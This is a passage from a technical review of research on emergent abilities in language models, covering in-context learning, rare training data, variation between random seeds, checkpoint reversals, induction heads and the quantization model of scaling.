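Few-shot tests also measure how well a model uses the examples in its prompt, a skill called in-context learning. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, argue that this skill accounts for most reported emergent abilities. They also think that models fine-tuned to follow instructions draw on the same skill when the prompt contains no examples.

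"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" tested models with neither solved examples nor instruction tuning, to see which abilities remain without in-context learning. Its more than 1,000 experiments covered 22 tasks and models with 60 million to 175 billion parameters. The paper found no evidence that reasoning abilities emerge independently of in-context learning, and attributed the reported abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

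This account shifts the question to in-context learning more than it explains the jumps. If in-context learning arrives suddenly at some scale, then at least one ability is emergent, and many others depend on it. If it improves gradually, something else has to turn that improvement into a jump. A harsh metric could do that, so the account is compatible with the metric-artifact hypothesis. Berti and colleagues describe in-context learning as dependent on scale but fragile, because changes in the data can disrupt it and it can fade again during training.

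When tested without examples, a base model may follow a question with more questions, as a worksheet would, because it hasn't recognized that an answer is expected. Such a failure is weak evidence that the model can't reason. Hu and Frank's results suggest that demands of this kind hurt weaker models' performance most.

For MMLU, there is also direct evidence against the account. If the bend marked the point at which models learn to use solved examples, removing the examples should move it or make it disappear. Snell and colleagues tested models without instruction tuning and found the bend in the same place with five examples and with none. Results might differ for arithmetic or tasks with unfamiliar rules, because the examples in those tasks show the model what to do.

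Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Berti and colleagues note that people also use the word for any ability that a model acquires from next-token prediction without specific training, whether or not it appears suddenly. Havlík thinks emergence is a property of the whole network that arises from the interaction of simple parts, and that the debates about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning all miss this.

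### Rare tasks in the pretraining data

Fine-tuning trains a model on a task after pretraining, but researchers can also change how often the task occurs in the pretraining data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* to find out why small models fail to learn tasks that are within their capacity.

They began with a simplified network that has room for a fixed number of features. Each feature has a utility, which is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task:

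$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task *k* and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the importance of its feature *j*. After long training, the network keeps the features with the highest utilities.

Suppose that a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and that each task's features have importances of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.11, all higher than the 0.1 of the rare task's best feature. A network therefore needs room for five features to learn anything about the rare task, and with room for only four it learns nothing about it, however long it trains. If the rare task made up 25% of the data, its best feature would have a utility of 0.25 and rank third, so room for three would be enough.

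The researchers trace this to interference between tasks. A small network learns a little from each rare example, but updates from common tasks undo the change before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has already learned the common tasks so well that they cause only weak updates, so what it learns from rare examples can build up.

To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, a comparison task and a form of addition, at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch of training data to one every ten batches. Both tasks used an arbitrary set of 100 tokens, so the models could not have learned them from ordinary text. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were infrequent, and they also succeeded on examples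 not seen in training. The models learned less when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, even though the total was the same.

The differences between models appeared in the loss on the comparison task as well as in accuracy, so the scoring rule did not create them. But with only five model sizes, the experiment can't show how abruptly the ability appears as models grow. The results explain why small models lack an ability better than they explain why the curve is steep. Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary explanations, and they did not test models above 4 billion parameters. They suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger.

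*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) does offer a reason for abruptness. The models it studies learn from a mixture of web text and a small collection dense with specialised knowledge. The amount a model learns from the collection can jump as the model grows or as the collection's share of the mixture rises. Gu and colleagues compare a model with limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, for whom the best selection of items can change suddenly when the bag gets slightly larger.

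For example, suppose each additional unit of capacity used for web text reduces the overall loss by less than the previous one did, while each unit used for the specialised collection reduces it by the same amount. A small model then has the lowest loss if all its capacity is used for web text. Once another unit used for web text would reduce the loss by less than that fixed amount, all further capacity should go to the collection. If specialised text makes up a larger share of the training data, the fixed amount is larger, so the switch happens at a smaller model size.

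Gu and colleagues found that the share of specialised text at which learning starts to rise sharply follows a power law in model size. Such a jump is real, because it reflects how much the model has learned rather than how researchers score it, but a developer who knows the law can predict it. Because the share depends on model size, a data mixture that works well for a large model may work poorly for a small one, and a developer who tests it on small models could wrongly conclude that the specialised text is useless.

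## Chance differences between training runs and checkpoints

Gu and colleagues found that a model's size and data mixture determine whether it learns a specialised collection of text. But two models with the same size and data can still develop different abilities, because their random seeds gave them different starting weights and a different order of training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao and colleagues use this variation to explain emergence. On their account, a training run either learns a given skill or doesn't, and scale raises the odds that it does. Developers usually train only one model of each size, so their plots can show a jump even when the odds rose gradually.

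### Gradual odds and sudden results

Suppose that a run scores 90% on a test if it learns the skill and 2% if it doesn't. If the chance of learning it is *q*, the average score over many runs is

$$\text{mean} = 0.90\,q + 0.02\,(1-q)$$

For four model sizes with rising odds, this gives:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run learns the skill | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
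| Average score | 11% | 28% | 55% | 81% |
| Most common score | 2% | 2% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, while the most common score jumps from 2% to 90% between the second and third sizes. The results are bimodal, meaning they fall into two separate clusters, and no run scores near 28% or 55%.

Someone who trains one model of each size will see each model score either 2% or 90%. In about 71% of cases, the scores switch once, from low to high, and look like a textbook emergent ability. The switch comes after size 1 in 15% of cases, after size 2 in 34% and after size 3 in 23%, so two laboratories using the same recipe could report different thresholds for the same ability. In another 25% of cases, a larger model fails although a smaller one succeeded.

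Under the metric-artifact hypothesis, a better metric should reveal the progress of small models. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a small model that was unlucky may have made no progress to reveal, and the developer would have to train more small models instead. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten runs will all fail 35% of the time, and a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

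### Adding longer numbers than in training

Zhao and colleagues measured the odds directly by training small transformers from scratch on addition. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits and the test problems used 40-digit numbers, so a model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that also works on longer numbers. Digits appeared in reverse order, which lets a model work out each carry as it writes, and a marker beside each digit showed its place. The researchers varied either the number of layers, from 1 to 12, or their width, and did 200 training runs at each size.

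At many sizes, the exact-match scores formed two clusters, separating runs that could add the longer numbers from runs that couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Some runs still failed at the largest sizes.

A plot with one run per size would not separate two thresholds. The lower is the size at which a few runs begin to succeed and form a second cluster, and the higher is the size at which most runs succeed. In the table above, the second cluster already exists at size 1, but most runs succeed only from size 3. A developer who trained extra runs at a size between the two thresholds would see that the ability is coming, but extra runs below the lower threshold would not help.

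Zhao and colleagues accept that the first threshold can be sudden, and they connect it with the minimum capacity that the task requires. Their clearest case is a counting task, in which the model writes out all the numbers between two given ones. Networks with a single layer counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but every one of them failed on sequences of length 60, however wide the layer was. With two layers, about three quarters of the runs succeeded, so adding one layer crossed both thresholds at once. The account explains why most runs may succeed only well after the first few do, but a jump in the chance of success still needs an explanation.

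More capacity doesn't always make a run more likely to succeed. Widening a four-layer network on the counting task first lowered the average score and then raised it again. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

### MMLU and English questions

Pretraining a language model dozens of times is expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started from an existing model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies, replaced the last layers of each with random weights, and trained them further on text that was 5%, 10% or more than 20% MMLU data. The share of MMLU data takes the place of scale here, much as the number of fine-tuning examples did in Snell and colleagues' work on moving the threshold.

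With 10% MMLU data, the copies fell into separate clusters on the MMLU test. The split was not visible in their losses on the training text, which formed a single, nearly symmetric peak.

The remaining experiment concerns English grammar. A model has to turn a statement into a question by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that instead moves the first auxiliary in the sentence produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules give the correct question for every training example, but they give different questions for the test sentences. A model therefore scores 100% on the test if it follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it follows the simpler one.

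The researchers trained 80 runs from scratch for each combination of network depth and training data. Besides the questions, the data contained statements that the model only had to copy. Some of these statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn, and such statements favour the grammatical rule. When they made up 10% of the copied statements, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80%. The individual runs split into one group at 0% and another at 80 to 100%. Even when all the copied statements had a clause in the middle, some runs learned the wrong rule.

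This experiment fits the idea of gradual odds less well than addition does. The average over 80 runs rose steeply, so the odds must have risen steeply too, at least between the data mixtures that the researchers tried. With 90% helpful sentences, greater depth also made both excellent scores and complete failure more likely. Three-layer networks all scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most of the larger six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

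### Do the clusters come from the metric?

A harsh metric can split training runs into two clusters even when the runs differ evenly in how strongly they favour the right answer. Suppose five runs give the right answer log-odds of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Their chances of being right are then 0.03%, 1.8%, 50%, 98.2% and 99.97%, so four of the five are near 0% or 100%. If all clusters arose this way, the luck-based explanation would be a version of the metric-artifact hypothesis, applied to differences between seeds rather than between model sizes.

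Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for the clusters under continuous metrics. For addition and counting they used what one can call the worst-token loss. It takes the token of each answer to which the model gave the lowest probability, and averages the loss on these tokens over all the test answers *X*:

$$\text{worst-token loss} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\max_i\left[-\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right]$$

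They chose the worst-token loss because errors are rare in these tasks, and an average over tokens would hide them. If a model gives every token in a 40-token answer a probability of 0.99, the average loss is 0.01. If the probability of one token falls to 0.01, the answer is almost certain to be wrong, but the average loss rises only to 0.12, while the worst-token loss rises from 0.01 to 4.6.

The two clusters remained under this metric, most clearly for addition. In the counting task, the failing runs formed a broad hump instead of a sharp peak.

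The worst-token loss is continuous, but a single badly predicted token determines its value, however well the model predicts the other 39. In the example, it nearly equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, and exact match depends on that probability. The result shows that the failing runs were not narrowly missing a cut-off, but they may still have learned most of what the successful runs had learned.

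The experiments on MMLU and grammar provide a better test because the researchers used plain negative log-likelihood, which is a continuous metric. The clusters again remained, and the researchers confirmed them with a dip test (*p* < 0.001), which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. Negative log-likelihood sometimes also separated groups that accuracy had merged, as it did among the copies of Qwen trained with 5% MMLU data, all of which did poorly. Under the metric-artifact hypothesis, a continuous metric should merge groups that accuracy separates, so the scoring rule is not the cause of the split in these experiments.

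### How much luck matters in full pretraining

It is less clear whether the same thing happens in large language models. The addition networks were tiny and learned a single task. In the Qwen experiment, all 80 copies shared the same pretrained lower layers, so the differences between them reflect chance in relearning the last layers, not chance in pretraining. Runs from scratch might vary more, because every layer would start from different weights, or less, because they would not involve repairing a damaged model. The researchers repeated the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using only 20 seeds for each data mixture, and again found clusters.

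Fully pretrained models with different seeds have mostly performed similarly. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation between the finished models was 0.1 points on HellaSwag, where they averaged 70%, and 0.5 points on GSM8K, where they averaged 4%. If one run in ten had mastered a benchmark and the rest had failed, as at size 1 in the invented example, the standard deviation would be about 26 points. However, ten runs can easily miss an outcome that has a one-in-ten chance, so these results are stronger evidence against frequent all-or-nothing differences on these benchmarks than against rare ones.

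On MMLU, the most relevant emergent test here, all ten models were still near chance, averaging 25.9%. Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU performance jumped at around 800 billion tokens under both accuracy and a continuous metric. The ten smaller models had stopped training at about a quarter of that number of tokens. We therefore can't tell from these runs whether some seeds would have jumped much earlier than others, which we would need to know to test the account on MMLU.

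Smaller models have been trained with more seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both the starting weights and the data order. Accuracy was generally consistent among runs of the same size. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss had spiked, so unstable training is a more likely explanation than bad luck in learning one skill. But on four of the eight benchmarks, all the models were guessing, so there was no sign of a lucky run on those tasks.

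Runs with similar scores can also give different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same option, on a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, that means the runs agree on roughly 62% of questions. Averages over several tasks vary even less than scores on single tasks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a collection of benchmarks, although their scores on one grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

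Chance differences between runs may be larger for patterns that are rare in the training text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each size. The runs first became more alike, while they were learning how frequent each word is, and then diverged as they began to use context. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest hardly did. On rare words, the runs ended up further apart than they had been before training, even though their losses had fallen almost without interruption. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that emergent abilities often depend on rare material, so these abilities may vary more by chance than a benchmark average would indicate.

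Some differences between seeds appear only after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task about angles, using only groups of cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. When they tested the models on questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Choosing the runs with the lowest pretraining loss would hardly have helped to find the more accurate models, since only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored 30% or more.

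This complicates the idea that equal loss means equal ability, which Du and colleagues had tested without fine-tuning. It also differs from the picture of runs that either learn a skill or fail. Most of the 278 models did badly, a middle group did somewhat better and a few did well, with no clean gap between them. Yang and Park could not attribute success to the starting weights or to the data order alone. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another run's data order, or its data order with another run's starting weights. They did trace success to how a model represents the cities internally. Copying a good run's internal representation into two bad runs raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%, while training them to imitate the good run's outputs left it at about 7%.

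Chance alone is a poor explanation for GPT-3's arithmetic results. If each run either learned addition or didn't, it would be hard to explain why the 13-billion-parameter model got about half of two-digit sums and 8% of three-digit sums right. Chance could still have shifted the model size at which accuracy rises sharply, but with only one run per size, nobody can tell by how much.

### Sudden reversals within one run

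Chance can also affect a single run, since the result may depend on when its developers stop training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, through pretraining with tests in which a model can go wrong by copying a superficial pattern. In one test, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run in order from 1 to 32. The next question is, for example, 68 − 62. A model that does the calculation answers 6, and one that continues the pattern answers 33.

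The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It lost and regained the ability within about 2% of the training it had done so far. Wen and colleagues call such reversals mode-hopping and found them in both families and on several other tests. In one of these tests, the solved examples label positive film reviews as negative, and the model has to follow the reversed labels. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model more often kept copying the pattern throughout training.

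The researchers checked several simpler explanations:

- **Evaluation noise.** The test has 494 questions, so chance in the choice of questions would move a score of 81% by only about 2 points. The researchers also averaged the results over four random selections of solved examples. On ten ordinary datasets, the same models' scores were stable.
- **The metric.** They replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting one, and the reversals remained.
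- **Unstable optimisation.** They trained a checkpoint for one more step on random pretraining text, and its answers hardly changed, even with a large step. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

The check on the metric is important because the questions are so alike that a small shift in the model could change its answers to all of them at once. If its log-odds for the right answer fell from 0.2 to −0.2 on every question, accuracy would fall from 100% to 0%, but the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers would only fall from 0.10 to −0.10. A fall in log-odds from 3 to −3 would have the same effect on accuracy, but would move that difference from 0.91 to −0.91. The swings also appear in the probabilities, so the cut-off alone does not explain them.

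The optimisation check excludes less, because it shows only that a single step doesn't flip the model's behaviour. Thousands of small steps could still carry it back and forth, and at the Pythia models' batch size of about 2 million tokens, training on 20 billion tokens takes about 10,000 steps. The averaging result is more informative, because if the checkpoints were only jittering around one good solution, their average should lie close to it and perform well.

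Wen and colleagues attribute the reversals to competition for limited capacity. Early in training, a model learns simple mechanisms that copy or continue patterns. Later it also learns mechanisms that identify the task. Both kinds share the network's limited capacity, and the data in each stretch of training may decide which kind determines the answer. The idea of competition for capacity comes from Gu and colleagues, whose specialised text consisted of invented biographies. When these made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues found the jumps in validation loss as well as in accuracy.

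To test the role of data, Wen and colleagues continued training a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on three selections of pretraining text. The reversals continued when the text was chosen at random. The model settled on copying when trained on text that had coincided with pattern-copying in the original run, and on calculating when trained on text that had coincided with correct calculation. This is good evidence that the data influence which behaviour the model settles on, though the researchers call the experiment preliminary and it covers only one of their tests. They did not measure how much capacity either mechanism uses, so the idea that the two compete for capacity remains a conjecture.

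The mechanisms also seem fairly specific. Whether a checkpoint followed reversed labels on one set of film reviews correlated only moderately (0.43) with whether it did so on another set, and the correlation between reviews and topic labels was near zero. A checkpoint that does badly on one of these tests has therefore not lost some general ability to reason. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* had already reported something similar on a smaller scale, with the loss on individual pieces of text suddenly rising and falling while the loss on the whole corpus fell smoothly.

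The choice of checkpoint can still matter after further training. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same further training in mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% and the later one 21% of attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue.

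The main consequence for the debate about emergence is that a single finished model may not represent its size, both because of its seed and because of when its training ended. This applies most to tests with a tempting wrong answer, since scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable from one checkpoint to the next. Two runs with different results may also be equally able to learn a skill, since one may have learned it and then lost it shortly before training stopped. Telling whether a run lost a skill or never learned it requires many checkpoints from many seeds, which the Pythia runs provide. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used these runs to connect sudden gains with particular attention patterns.

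## Sudden learning of internal mechanisms under a smooth loss curve

Some skills may depend on a mechanism inside the network whose parts are of little use separately. A model would then keep failing until the parts fit together, and improve quickly once they did. If so, the jump should also appear under a continuous metric. Most of the evidence comes from following single models through training, so explaining jumps between models of different sizes requires a further argument.

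### Induction heads

The best-studied mechanism of this kind continues repeated text. It consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens at each position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursleys" appears several times and ends in the tokens "urs" and "leys". One head copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "leys" records that "urs" came before it. When "urs" appears again, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that record to locate "leys" and raises its probability as the next token. The induction head can't do this until the earlier head works.

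Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same window. The loss on so many tokens changed at once that the overall loss curve had a visible bump. A few predictions got worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models predicted the name again and gave "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than before.

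To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could search by the previous token as well as the current one, without needing a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally never show this improvement, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from them and had only about 15 checkpoints for each, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible.

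This sudden change during training does not produce a jump as model size increases, because in-context learning appeared in the same training window and reached about the same level in every model with at least two layers.

### Grammar in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found a similar sequence in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Its loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this fall, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Soon afterwards the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether it gives the grammatical one of two similar sentences a higher probability. These abrupt changes remained with continuous metrics.

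They then trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. These models didn't form the grammatical heads and didn't acquire the more complex grammatical skills. This is stronger evidence than you get from removing heads from a finished model, because it shows the model needs the heads to learn those skills.

Rewarding the same attention throughout training sped up early progress but led to a worse model later. Penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at 100,000 steps, although the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the grammatical heads compete with other useful strategies. Across random seeds, the strength of the grammatical attention did not correlate with the models' abilities, so it would be a poor measure of how good a single finished model's grammar is.

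### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues studied the Pythia training runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. In their main task, the prompt contains a string and then repeats it without its last token. They counted the skill as present if the model's most probable next token was the missing one.

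Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The same pattern appeared when models had to complete a word that had appeared before, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence received something.

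To find out what had changed, they compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced one head's pattern with the later version. They left all the weights unchanged.
3. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 heads whose replacement raised the probability of the right token most.
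4. They replaced the patterns of all 16 at once.

Replacing the 16 heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Replacing fewer recovered less, so the skill depended on more than one head. For the copying task, one of the 16 heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model should copy, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues describe.

The earlier checkpoint could therefore already turn the right information into the right answer, but did not yet attend to it. For copying, however, an attention pattern that points to the missing token almost supplies the answer, so the checkpoint had little left to do. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large recovery more likely. In the sentence about two people, too, the patterns helped supply the answer, because one of the heads changed from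 attending to "John" to attending to "Mary", the correct answer.

Each test used a single prompt because the skill appeared at different training steps for different prompts of the same task. When Baherwani and colleagues compared copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts shared an average of about 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The prompts therefore rely on partly the same mechanism. Jumps on single prompts may not produce a jump on a whole benchmark.

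For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are also too far apart to show exactly how abrupt a change was. They are saved every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which is almost as long as the whole window in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models. A probability that rose evenly over 1,000 steps would look like a vertical jump on these plots.

Baherwani and colleagues present the jumps in probability as evidence against the metric-artifact hypothesis, since probability is a continuous metric. But probability can make steady progress look sudden. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and then nearly 1, its negative log-likelihood falls by about 2.3 each time, but nearly all the gain in probability comes at the last step. The Pythia plots use probability, so the jumps they show could still come from steady progress.

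### Supplying the right pattern

The researchers' experiments on artificial tasks avoid this problem because the loss itself stays flat and then drops. In one task, a small transformer sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). The three positions differ from one output bit to the next but stay fixed throughout training, so the model has to learn which positions to attend to for each output bit.

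Parity is hard to learn step by step. If the answer depends on the first, fifth and ninth bits, knowing only the first and fifth gives no information about it, since the ninth is equally likely to change the answer or not. Each output bit could depend on any of 560 possible sets of three positions.

The overall loss stayed on long plateaus and then fell in sharp drops. Each drop came from a sudden fall in the loss on one output bit. In one case, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from attending almost evenly to all the inputs to attending to the right ones. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

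The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on 8 of the 16 inputs, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus learned the task in fewer than 1,000. The plateau therefore came from having to find the right attention pattern, since the calculation that followed was easy to learn.

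Longer inputs made the search harder. With 32 bits instead of 16, models learned almost no versions within 10,000 steps except those in which each output depended on one input or on all of them. In another task, each cell depended only on its neighbours in the previous row. Longer rows produced a longer plateau, but with the attention bonus it lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length.

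*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives how long an induction head takes to emerge in a simplified transformer. The time grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it about four times as long. The timing of a sudden change can therefore be predictable, at least in a model simple enough to analyse.

Parity is an extreme case because a partly correct attention pattern doesn't help predict the answer. In a language model, a head that attends to the right earlier word half the time still improves predictions, so many natural skills may have shorter plateaus or none. Baherwani and colleagues also note that the positions to attend to are fixed in their artificial tasks, whereas an induction head's target depends on the content of the text. The Pythia models they used all have fewer than a billion parameters,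 and the skills are elementary.

### From training time to model size

If larger models acquire a mechanism in fewer training steps, stopping every model at the same step can produce a jump in ability as model size increases. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks at once and recorded when each model's accuracy first stayed above 50%. The table illustrates the effect with the results for multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit one, and adds which models would have had the skill if training had stopped after 5,000 or 10,000 steps.

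| Parameters (millions) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 25 | 85 | 151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until the skill appears | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |
| Skill present after 5,000 steps | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Skill present after 10,000 steps | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The time to learn the skill falls gradually as models grow, but after 5,000 steps the skill seems to appear at a threshold between 1.8 and 7.4 million parameters. After 10,000 steps, there is no threshold. A reported threshold in model size may therefore depend as much on training time as on model size. Billa used a lower learning rate for the three larger models, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of size.

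Size has only a weak effect here, since a model 370 times as large still needs about half as many steps. The jump would appear only if training stopped in a fairly narrow window. The argument works better for skills whose learning time depends more on size, and for skills that small models never learn, as happened with some Pythia seeds.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn faster partly because they have more attention heads, each of which is a separate chance to learn the right pattern. On both artificial tasks, more heads meant a lower final loss. On the parity task, a model with 128 very small heads learned quickly, but adding layers made performance worse, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task in 10,000 steps. Parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly a model learns a particular mechanism.

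### Why the average loss stays smooth

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that sudden learning is compatible with smooth power laws for pretraining loss if a model learns a very large number of separate skills, most of them rare. The paper calls these skills "quanta" and assumes that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it.

Number the skills from the most to the least frequently useful, and let skill *k* matter for a share of tokens

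$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where *α* is a positive constant and *ζ*(*α* + 1) is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all *k*, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that its loss is *b* without that skill and *a* with it. Models learn the most useful skills first, so a model with *n* skills has the first *n* on the list. Its average loss is

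$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

For large *n*, an integral is a good approximation to the sum:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This gives

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The loss above *a* is therefore a power law in the number of skills, *n*. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size *N*, and the loss above *a* falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a model instead needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each skill, *n* grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ with the number of training examples *D*, and the loss above *a* falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

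Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, the most common skill matters for about 8% of tokens and the millionth most common for one token in 40 million, so learning the millionth would not visibly change the average loss. A model that had learned the first million skills would still lack the skills needed for about 30% of tokens.

The researchers built a dataset of 500 parity problems to match these assumptions, with problem frequencies that followed a power law. Small networks learned each problem rather suddenly, at different points in training and at different network sizes, while their average loss followed a power law. This shows that sudden learning can produce a smooth average loss, but not that it does so in language models.

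Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on single tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on several skills at once, but also note that it might be simpler to treat learning as gradual. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

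The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that skills emerge in a fairly consistent order, with simple skills combining into more complex ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps, and proposes alternatives, including one in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes.

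The derivation shows that sudden drops in loss on individual tasks can produce a smooth average. Gradual improvement on every task would produce one too, so a smooth average loss isn't evidence for either pattern. It therefore can't support the metric-artifact hypothesis's assumption that loss falls smoothly on each task. Researchers have to break the loss down by task to find out which is happening.

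### Splitting the loss by token and by direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tracked the loss on each token separately, then divided every change in that loss among directions in which training had moved the model's weights. The second step is meant to separate skills that affect the same token. For example, getting one digit of a sum right may require both adding the two digits above it and carrying a 1, and a model may learn these at different times.

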